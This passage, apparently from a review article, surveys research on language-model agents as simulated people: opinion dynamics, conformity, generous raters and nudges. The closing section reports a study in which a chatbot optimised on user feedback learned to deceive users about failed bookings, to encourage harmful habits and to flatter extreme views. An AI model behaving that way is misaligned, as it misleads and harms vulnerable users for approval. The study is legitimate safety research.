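$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\, x_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how open people are to influence. The remaining weight, $1-\lambda$, stays on each person's starting opinion, so the group moves closer together without fully agreeing. In bounded-confidence models, people average only over opinions fairly close to their own, which can split a group into camps that no longer affect each other.

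Under all three rules, a new opinion lies between opinions that group members hold or started with, so if everyone starts between 0.1 and 0.3, nobody can reach 0.4. Groups of language models do move outside their starting range, which is good evidence that something besides mutual influence is changing their opinions.

### Deniers who talked themselves out of denial

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example. Each of its ten GPT-3.5 agents had a name, a job, a political leaning and a starting opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with two agents at each of the five positions. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet and another read it and described its reaction, which a separate model turned into a score. All 15 topics, such as whether the September 11 attacks were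 an inside job, had a known answer. The researchers worded each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one.

In some runs, they also instructed the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. The weak version made agents "more likely" to believe supporting information, while the strong version told them to dismiss everything else completely. The table shows the average final opinion, with the standard deviation in brackets. The agents' initial opinions had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

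| Instruction | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 (0.60) | 0.52 (0.66) |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 (0.87) | 0.56 (0.95) |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 (1.24) | −0.10 (1.52) |

The agents moved towards the truth and towards one another without the confirmation bias instruction, but stayed divided with it. Chuang and colleagues point out that traditional formula-based simulations also fragment when their agents have confirmation bias. But on true claims, the strong instruction left both the average opinion and the spread of opinions almost unchanged. The agents were told to dismiss opposing views and apparently did, so their division is weak evidence of how confirmation bias works in people.

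Two further tests suggest that the move towards the truth did not depend on discussion. When agents answered ten times without reading anyone's tweets, their opinions also tended to move towards the truth. In another run, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax. Averaging their opinions would have left them at 2, but they ended at −1.3. That is a shift across more than 80% of the scale, far more than real believers in conspiracy theories moved after a chatbot had argued against them.

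The wording of the claim mattered a great deal. Ten agents who initially strongly rejected the claim that global warming is real held the same belief as the ten above, but they moved only from −2 to −1.2 and remained deniers. Chuang and colleagues suspect that developers train models harder to refute falsehoods than to endorse truths. If the pull towards the truth is equally strong for both wordings, and the agents also tend to reject whatever claim they are given, the averages in the table imply that the pull is roughly 0.9 points and the tendency to reject claims is roughly 0.4.

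The results were similar with GPT-4, with the open model Vicuna, and with 20 agents. The models are now old, and no human group discussed the same claims.

### How a shared anchor moves a group

The pull of a model anchor can explain how a group leaves its starting range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents start at 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each gives a weight of 0.6 to its own opinion, 0.3 to the other agent's and 0.1 to an anchor of 0.9:

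$$x_i(t+1) = 0.6\,x_i(t) + 0.3\,x_j(t) + 0.1 \times 0.9$$

In the last two columns, the same agents have no anchor and give two-thirds of the weight to themselves and one-third to each other.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Average | Gap | Average without anchor | Gap without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
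| 2 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.390 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

With the anchor, the average passes the highest starting opinion by the second round and keeps rising towards 0.9, but without it the average never moves. Stubborn Friedkin-Johnsen agents would not move the average either, because each is pulled back to its own starting opinion instead of a shared anchor.

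The weight on the anchor affects only how quickly the group reaches it. At a weight of 0.01, the average would still be about 0.27 after ten rounds, but it would reach 0.8 after about 200. A short pilot can therefore miss an anchor that determines the outcome of a long simulation.

The gap between the agents shrinks almost equally fast with or without an anchor, so a researcher could not tell from the speed of agreement alone whether an anchor was present.

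### Truth, agreement or the model's own opinion

On the topics Chuang and colleagues used, the truth, the scientific consensus and the model's trained opinion were usually the same. Their result could therefore come from a truth bias (a pull towards accurate answers) or from a pull towards the model's trained opinion, which happened to be accurate. A consensus bias, a pull towards agreement as such, may also have helped the agents converge. These explanations make different predictions about other kinds of topic.

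| Test | Truth bias | Consensus bias | Model anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents start with a wrong answer | Group moves to the right answer | Group settles near the majority | Group moves to the model's own answer, right or wrong |
| A question of values, with a large majority on one side | No prediction | Group settles near the majority | Group leans the same way whichever side starts ahead |
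| Agents answer repeatedly without any discussion | Answers move towards the truth | No movement | Answers move towards the model's own view |

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reports the second test, which ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on topics such as euthanasia, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The groups usually came close to agreement. The DeGroot model predicts that they would settle on a weighted average of their starting opinions, but when that prediction was sorted into for, neutral or against, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

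The researchers then started groups with a large majority for or against bitcoin or veganism. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups leaned in favour instead. Neither question has a true answer, so a truth bias cannot explain these results. A simple pull towards the majority cannot explain them either, because it would not favour one side.

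There also seems to be a pull towards agreement. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, had 18 agents without personas decide whether "Thing A" should get full, partial or no funding. Random pairs of agents exchanged opinions over 90 rounds. When the three positions started out equally common, 97% of the Llama 3 agents ended up favouring partial funding. The agents explained this as a fair compromise, and pairs that already agreed did not change their figures. The percentage is weak evidence, since "partial" covers everything between none and all, and simple averaging would put almost every agent there. The agents' explanations about compromise are stronger evidence.

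Cisneros-Velarde identifies two other biases. One is caution, a tendency to stay with no funding or to avoid naming a figure. With a small Mistral model, 91% of agents ended in that category. The other is a safety bias against harmful items. When "destructive bombs" replaced the neutral "Thing A" and 16 of the 18 Llama agents started in favour of full funding, 83% ended up against any funding. With Thing A and the same starting opinions, none did.

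But with an even start, two-thirds of the Llama agents still gave the bombs some money, apparently because compromise outweighed their ethical objections. When agents picked one of the three options instead of writing freely, the safety bias no longer led them to refuse to fund the bombs.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that the agents' shared bias and their tendency to conform combine to lock a group into a biased position. Groups that mixed different kinds of agent were less likely to get stuck.

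### How much of the movement is real influence

Two teams have tried to measure the different pulls in a single formula. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied pairs of agents that argued for five rounds. The twelve topics ranged from vaccines and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. Their statistical model splits each change of opinion into four parts:

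- movement towards the partner's opinion, which is the genuine interaction
- topic bias, a pull towards the model's own view of the question
- agreement bias, a tendency to agree with any statement
- anchoring bias, a pull towards the position of whoever spoke first, which is unrelated to the model anchor

They separated topic bias from agreement bias by also asking about the negated statement. A model that prefers pizza should reject the claim that pizza is not better than sushi, while a model that agrees with everything will accept both versions. The rough calculation above, on Chuang and colleagues' results, uses the same idea.

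Topic bias explained more of the opinion change than any other single component in all six models. Agreement bias was strong in a small Llama model, reversed in a Qwen model, and close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In these last two models, the most capable of the six, the partner's influence tended to be larger than the topic bias. Part of the reason is that they changed their opinions least, so their biases were small in absolute terms.

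The anchors were strongest on questions with a scientific consensus and closer to neutral on matters of taste. When Brockers and colleagues trained a Mixtral model on Telegram messages about climate change, its anchor moved towards whichever opinion the messages expressed. Taubenfeld's Republican training had a similar effect on debaters.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked at networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. They extended the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with an anchor, so the worked example above is a simple case of their formula:

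$$x(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}} W x(t) + \lambda_0\, x(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

Here $W$ contains the weights each agent gives itself and its neighbours, $b$ is the anchor, and the three $\lambda$ weights add up to 1. Adding the anchor reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The anchor's weight was between 0.17 and 0.37. The weight on the agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly restated that opinion. Giving like-minded neighbours more weight hardly improved the predictions.

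How much neighbours influenced agents varied widely between models. On gun control, the weight on neighbours was 0.004 for Llama 3.1 agents, against 0.29 for the anchor, so they barely responded to each other. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 agents usually responded more to what others wrote. Probine and colleagues warn that the anchor in their formula may not be purely an opinion. They scored each post by its similarity to two reference texts, one for the claim and one against, and an unbalanced pair would shift every agent's score in the same direction.

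He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the classic rules. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, and the results were largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. But Noah is invented, so a language model has little reason to hold a prior view of him, and opinions are much easier for the classic rules to describe when no prior view influences them. A good fit was also easier to get because estimating who influences whom among five agents takes 20 free weights, and 20 rounds provide only 95 new opinions to fit. If the agents settle early, most of those opinions just repeat the previous round, which almost any averaging rule can predict.

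### Anchors that are not the truth

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked each for the most likely diseases, with probabilities. In each of five rounds, every agent then saw one other agent's answer and revised its own. The researchers fitted a rule in which an unseen anchor, which need not be correct, pulls every agent's answer towards it. They used two runs of each case to predict a third.

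For Llama 3.1, the rule with an anchor explained 44% of the variation in how the probabilities changed, compared with about 5% for the classic rules. It did no better than the classic rules for Qwen 3, and much worse for gpt-oss. The Llama 3.1 result is consistent with the study by Probine and colleagues, where that model responded least to its neighbours. But Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on Llama 3.1 alone.

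They also counted how often an agent's probability for the correct disease left the range of the group's first answers. With a tolerance of 0.02, this happened in about 75% of runs for all three models. Random variation alone could produce that. There are three first answers and fifteen later ones, so if all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later ones 83% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.10, Llama 3.1 left the range in 77% of runs and the other two models in about a quarter, which is harder to attribute to chance.

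Llama 3.1 moved the most and was the least accurate, with the correct disease ranked first in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. If the anchors were simply the truth, the model with the strongest evidence of an anchor should not be the least accurate. The sample is only ten cases, but the result suggests that Chuang's agents converged on the truth because their model had learned it, not because discussion among models tends to find it.

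### Persuaders in a network

In most of these simulations, no agent has a goal, but *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) adds agents instructed to persuade. It covers 4,400 runs on networks of 18 to 42 agents, with 55 policy statements and four models from OpenAI and Google. Agents could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent a seven-option question and calculated its belief from the probabilities the model gave to the options.

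With one persuader, the agents' average beliefs generally moved towards the persuader and away from the model's own view, which was measured beforehand without any persona or messages. With two persuaders on opposite sides, average beliefs ended up much closer to the model's view. That view seems to determine the outcome when the opposing arguments roughly balance. Every run had at least one persuader, though, so it is unclear how far the agents would have moved towards the model's view without one.

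The cascade in the title is the effect of agents passing on a persuader's position without being told to persuade anyone. When two persuaders competed, the messages an agent saw directly from one of them were associated with a shift of 0.16 to 0.32 over the run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relayed messages from the persuader who argued against the statement were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. With a single persuader, beliefs also moved, but the number of messages an agent saw barely predicted its movement. The number of messages therefore cannot fully explain the shifts, and the authors present its link to belief change as an association, not a cause.

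Only 0.18% of the agents' messages stated a reversal, and about 12% softened a position. A researcher who judged opinions from the posts alone would have missed most of the changes in opinion. Nobody has compared these networks with real ones, so it is not known whether people's posts reveal as little about their changes of mind.

### Asch's lines

Asch's participants only had to say which of three lines matched a standard line. The rest of the group were actors, and when they all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to 5.5%.

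The conformity rate across all twelve open models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* was 13.3% on questions that each model had answered correctly alone, and 6.7% when the models had to reason before answering. In one well-known experiment, people's conformity rose to 58% when they were told that the majority belonged to their own group and fell to 8% when they were told it belonged to another group. The models' rates moved in the same directions but much less, to 16.7% and 7.6%. Adding a dissenting ally from the majority's own group ought to have made it easier for the models to disagree, but it did not change their conformity.

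So language models playing Asch's participants would probably conform too little, whereas groups of them discussing opinions agree too much. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They gave six current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, sentences with a missing word and sampled each model's answer 100 times. Then they gave each model a choice of words and told it that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

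| The word the group picked | Rise in how often the model chose it, with ten others |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote itself | 49 points |
| One it never wrote, but close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| One it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| One with a very different meaning | 0 points |

Increasing the group from five to ten participants made almost no difference. The models moved towards the group's answer when it was already plausible and ignored it otherwise. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where people want to fit in. Asch's participants gave answers that contradicted what they saw, which looks more like normative influence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use these terms without claiming that models feel social pressure.

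No people did the sentence task, so the 49 points may not be excessive. Someone torn between two good words might sensibly follow ten others. Still, nearly every position on a political question is plausible, so a model will give way more easily there than on a factual question with an obvious answer. This would explain the strong conformity that Proma and colleagues found on political statements. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou add that a group could lead a model a long way through small, plausible steps, which is roughly what happens in a long discussion.

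Separating truth bias from consensus bias directly requires a group that is right in one condition and wrong in the other. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) includes both conditions, with six other agents who all give either the correct answer or an incorrect one. A model with only a consensus bias would follow them equally often in both. Comparisons with humans must also use the same kind of question, since people conformed differently on factual questions and matters of opinion in 1969 research cited in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024).

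### Why a matching curve proves little

Researchers often defend a group simulation by showing that it produces a familiar pattern, such as polarisation. In a study by Yazici and colleagues, disagreement in the simulated groups halved in close to the number of rounds that DeGroot's theory predicts for a given network. But the theory was no better than chance at predicting what the groups would agree on. In the worked example, too, the gap closed at nearly the same speed with or without an anchor. The researchers had also written the weights each agent should give itself and its neighbours into most of the prompts, which may have helped the timing to match.

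Groups of models can also show minority tipping, a familiar pattern in which a small committed group changes everyone's mind. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes this and proposes storing each agent's belief explicitly outside the model. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) traces how flaws in single agents, such as sycophancy and persona drift, can spread through their interactions and appear as artificial consensus or spurious polarisation in the group. A simulated group may therefore behave like a human one, but for different reasons.

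*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues for limiting the claims made from such simulations, which it considers mainly useful for uncovering patterns and suggesting hypotheses. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes a stronger test, in which the researcher changes something that the supposed rule depends on and measures the effect. This is needed because observing a pattern does not show which rule produced it.

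Suppose a simulated group stays split into two camps, at about 0.2 and 0.8. The agents might be ignoring everything they read, as the strong instruction from Chuang and colleagues told them to. They might be stubborn, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, or they might be ignoring only opinions more than 0.4 away from their own, as in a bounded-confidence model. All three would produce much the same curve, but they would respond differently if moderate messages at 0.5 were added for a few rounds and then removed. Agents that ignore everything would not move. Stubborn agents would move inwards and then go back. Bounded-confidence agents would move inwards until the camps were within 0.4 of each other, and then merge.

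If a researcher ran the same intervention with people and tracked individuals as well as the group's average, the results would show which of the three, if any, people resemble.

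## Ratings and choices: how easily simulated users are pleased and steered

Developers who test chatbots on simulated users often care more about the users' satisfaction and choices than their opinions. Simulated users may be easier to please than people, or easier to steer with flattery, a confident tone or a preselected option. These two faults affect the developer differently, and most existing comparisons can detect only whether simulated users are easier to please.

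### An easy customer

The largest comparison is the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop while a language model plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and combined the results in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

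$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four $D$ scores compare how customers write, how they give out information, how they handle clarification and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average over several habits. If a simulator shows a habit at rate $M$ and people show it at rate $H$, the score for that habit is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

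GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. To calculate ECE (expected calibration error), the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty bands and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. Eval is 100 minus the average gap between the simulator's ratings and people's, with the gap measured as a percentage of the rating scale.

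Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, well above the best simulator's 76.0. But a single score can hide differences between measures. Of all 31 simulators, Claude 3 Haiku had the ratings closest to people's and the writing style furthest from people's. The index doesn't measure whether a customer gives in to pressure.

The simulated users were very cooperative. When asked for a name and postcode, one person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full, friendly sentences. That person needed eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three. About 29% of people's turns were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a human customer just repeated that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and suggested working on something else.

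The evidence that simulators lack frustration is weaker than these examples suggest. Zhou and colleagues counted emotional and accusatory words over the whole conversation, not just after the agent made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, words such as "frustrated" or "ugh" appeared in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5-mini. People seem to have shown their impatience mostly by being curt. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, it used emotional words less often (0.7%), and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

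The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, according to the benchmark's automatic check of the database. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave it a lower one, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the role instructions. The human figure is also imperfect, because paid participants pretending to need a flight may make mistakes that real travellers would not. But a customer who volunteers every detail does make the job easier, and this helps some agents more than others, because an agent that is good at drawing information out of people loses its advantage.

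### Praise and high scores

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent. Zhou and colleagues compared their answers with those of GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its overall score was about 0.7 points higher out of 5. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants (by 0.15 points) about whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper's abstract calls simulated feedback uniformly more positive.

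The rating gap is hard to judge because the human score looks too high. People's Eval score against one another was 97.4, so their ratings differed by an average of 2.6% of the scale. Neighbouring answers are at least a quarter of the scale apart. For individuals to agree that closely, two people would have had to tick the same box about nine times in ten after separate conversations. The figure probably compares group averages. If so, the simulators' scores, mostly between 70 and 78, include ordinary disagreement between individuals that the human figure leaves out.

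Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found an even larger difference in praise. They had 146 people hold 2,124 conversations with AI assistants about planning a trip or a meal, choosing a gift or learning a skill, and generated 1,856 conversations with simulated users. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, who usually gave no feedback. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people.

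The participants and the simulated users then rated their own conversations from 0 to 2. Outside human raters also scored the simulated users' conversations, which helps show where the higher ratings come from.

| Average rating (0–2) | People, own conversations | Outside human raters, simulated users' conversations | Simulated users, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.65 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
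| Practical usefulness | 1.57 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Variety of options | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.91 |

The last two columns cover the same conversations, so the difference between them, 0.12 to 0.29 points, comes from the raters. On detail and usefulness, more than half of the total gap between people and simulated users remains when humans do all the rating. Some of the remaining gap may come from easier conversations, and some from using outside raters, who don't have to take the trip. The assistants also differed, since people talked to models from several developers and simulated users talked only to OpenAI's.

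*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a framework called realsim to compare the feedback that real and simulated users give during a conversation. The researchers took 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots from public collections, each with at least four user turns on a single task. A model summarised each task, and seven simulators tried to accomplish the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers labelled every user turn, for example as explicit praise, explicit criticism, a request to try again or no feedback.

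They measured the difference as the share of labels that would have to change for the two sets to match. It was 6.7% for the model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, and 25 to 45% for prompted models. A fitting persona in the prompt, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes for a question about diabetes, hardly helped. GPT-5.2 scored 27.5% with a generic persona and 27.3% with a fitting one.

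The trained model had an advantage because some test conversations came from the collection used to train it. The simulated users may also have had slightly more to praise, because they talked to GPT-4o-mini while the real users had talked to other chatbots. That could not explain all of the difference, because the trained simulator talked to GPT-4o-mini too.

Researchers also simulate users to test recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, SimUSER, which gives simulated users personas and compares their clicks and engagement with real behaviour. This tests whether simulated users' tastes match people's. To learn whether simulated users are also too easily persuaded, researchers would have to recommend the same film with and without an enthusiastic pitch, then compare the change in their ratings with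 the change in people's.

### A generous rater and a persuadable one

A generous simulator adds about the same amount to every system's rating. A persuadable one adds more for systems that do more to influence it, such as flattering the user or sounding certain. In the invented example below, people and two simulators rate four assistants out of 10.

| Assistant | People | Generous simulator | Persuadable simulator |
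|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and flattering | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Accurate and plain | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Careless and flattering | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Careless and plain | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The generous simulator rates every assistant 2 points too high, but it ranks them all as people do, so a developer who used it to choose between any two would choose correctly. The persuadable simulator matches people's ratings of the plain assistants exactly, but it rates the careless flatterer above the accurate plain assistant.

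Common measures of accuracy can miss this. The persuadable simulator's mean absolute error is 1 point, half the generous simulator's, and its ranking of the four assistants has a correlation of 0.8 with people's, which most researchers would call strong. The fault is visible only when we compare the effect of flattery, which raises people's ratings by 0.5 points and the persuadable simulator's by 2.5. People do like some flattery in this example, so a simulator that ignored it would also be wrong.

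Even if simulated users inflate every rating by the same amount, differences between ratings shrink when the higher ones reach the top of the scale. In the study by Wang and colleagues, outside raters gave the simulated users' gift conversations 1.99 out of 2 for variety and their recipe conversations 0.65. The simulated users gave 2.00 and 1.59. The order is the same, but the gap shrank from 1.34 points to 0.41, so a smaller difference between two systems could easily disappear.

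Telling the two kinds of rater apart requires both people and simulators to rate at least two systems that differ in how hard they try to please or convince. Zhou and colleagues collected human ratings of only one agent. They later reran five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had no people talk to it. The simulators' Eval scores in the rerun were apparently carried over from the main test, since they are identical. The bonus varies with what the survey question asks users to judge, but that variation doesn't show whether flattery would increase it.

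The realsim data are further weak evidence that the bonus varies. Liu and colleagues checked whether each kind of feedback was more common in the same subjects for simulated users as for people, across 16 subjects from cybersecurity to songwriting. If simulated users gave the same surplus of praise in every subject, this correlation would still be high. It averaged 0.29 to 0.45 for the prompted simulators and 0.59 for the trained one. With only 50 to 95 conversations per subject, chance must have lowered all of these figures, but it presumably affected the trained model about as much as the others. Prompted simulators therefore seem to be pleased by somewhat different things than people are, though not necessarily by flattery.

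SimulatorArena, which used simulators to rank AI assistants, offers more encouraging evidence. Hathidara and colleagues report that its rankings correlated strongly with human judges' on mathematics tutoring and document writing. We would expect this agreement if the simulators were generous raters, but also if they were persuadable and the assistants all flattered their users about equally, as commercial assistants might. A stronger test would give one assistant two sets of instructions, one of them asking for flattery, and have people and simulators rate both versions.

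### Defaults, suggestions and labels

Experiments on nudges already have this structure. A nudge changes how options are presented to make one of them more likely to be chosen, without removing any option or changing its price much. Researchers measure choices with and without the nudge, so they can directly compare its effects on people and models if both take part.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. Players choose between baskets of prizes whose contents are hidden, and can spend points to uncover a cell. Some rounds offered a default basket, while others suggested a basket before or after the player chose, or required fewer points to uncover the cells for one prize. A second study by members of the same team, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying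 AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop. Some products carried labels such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also chose between the same pairs.

| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket: chosen without and with the nudge | 51%, then 88% | 89 to 100% with the nudge |
| Basket suggested before the choice: taken | 37% | 62 to 99% |
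| Basket suggested after the choice: taken | 34% | 13% and 15% for two models, 43% for another, significantly above people for the rest |
| Cheaper cells: opened first without and with the nudge | 58%, then 81% | 88 to 98% with the nudge for three models, mostly below people for the rest |
| Label in the shop: rise in the chance of being chosen | 9.9 points | −4.0 to 37.2 points |

The title's claim of hypersensitivity best fits the results for early suggestions. It also fits most of the models' results for defaults, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as likely as people to end up with the default basket. With late suggestions and cheaper cells, some models were more easily steered than people and others less.

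Accepting the default was often a good choice, because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. People averaged about 161 points without this nudge and 175 with it, while the models averaged between 176 and 180 with it. Accepting such a default every time is appropriate for an assistant but unrealistic for a simulated user, because 12% of people ended up with another basket. Early suggestions, by contrast, pointed to a basket chosen at random. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With early suggestions, people earned 172 and GPT-4o earned no more than 159.

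The shop results are more mixed than the paper's summary implies. Cherep and colleagues report that the models' biases exceeded people's on every measure, but only eight of the 17 models responded more strongly to the labels than people did. The median model's effect was 8.8 points, close to the 9.9 points for people. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 37.2 points, and several small models barely responded. The human figure is imprecise, with a margin of error of at least 7 points.

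The labels affected the models more when the two products had the same price and customer rating, by as much as 62 points for GPT-4o. No people took that version of the test, but they would probably also respond more to a label if nothing else distinguished the products. Some labels, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", were also real advantages that a shopper would have good reason to consider.

In *Who can be nudged?*, a human experiment by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, shoppers chose between two products in each of six grocery categories, such as milk and pasta. The shop had either preselected one product or labelled it as the one customers recommended most, and both nudges worked. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the shop and tested six recent models in it, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet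 4.6, across 3,600 runs. A model that ignored the nudge would have picked the nudged product half the time.

The models kept the preselected product 92% of the time when they answered without reasoning and 86% of the time when they reasoned at length. For the socially endorsed product, the figures were 96% and 98%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that the models responded more strongly than the original participants. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. A developer who switches reasoning off to save money might therefore turn a simulated shopper that ignores defaults into one that usually accepts them.

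One likely reason for such high figures is that the models had no other information on which to base a choice. Ingendahl and colleagues had selected pairs of products that people liked about equally on average, but an individual may still strongly prefer one kind of bread. A model told only to pick its favourite has never tasted either, so any hint can decide its choice. Simulated users might be harder to steer if their prompts included the person's tastes, much as simulated opinions were more realistic when they began from the person's actual stance.

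The models in all three studies acted for themselves or on behalf of a user, and none was asked to play a particular person. The closest evidence on personas comes from a further test in the online shop, where Cherep and colleagues told six models about the user they were shopping for. The models chose the product with an expert's endorsement almost every time if the user highly valued expert recommendations, but the endorsement had almost no effect if the user distrusted experts.

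A simulated population built from such descriptions could match how people respond to one endorsement and still mispredict how they respond to a stronger one. If 20 of 100 simulated shoppers always chose the endorsed product and the other 80 ignored the endorsement, choices would shift by 10 points, almost the same as the 9.9-point shift in people. A stronger endorsement would have no further effect, because the 20 would already choose the product every time and the 80 would still ignore the endorsement.

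## Training against users prompted to be vulnerable

Researchers sometimes prompt some simulated users to have a weakness, train a chatbot on feedback from all the users, and check whether it starts to treat the ones with the weakness differently. Because the researchers are studying the chatbot, these users don't have to be typical of real people, as long as such people could exist.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They call a user gameable if flattery, deception or other harmful means can get positive feedback from that user.

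### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings in four environments, so the chatbot never trained on the same one twice.

| Environment | What the user brings | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A temptation, such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
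| Booking | A request for tickets or a table, which the booking tool always fails to process | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

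In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers used ratings because models did very badly when asked directly to give an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from examples marked good or bad, and used the new version in the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user, except in the advice environment, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini.

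When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and users who enjoy the harmful thing they were unsure about. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

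### How the researchers wrote a gameable user

In the therapy environment, the researchers split the users into two types, because it is especially implausible that everyone wants a therapist to encourage their worst habits. The chatbot saw notes on each user, as if from earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and easily convinced by it, while the others were independent and made their own decisions.

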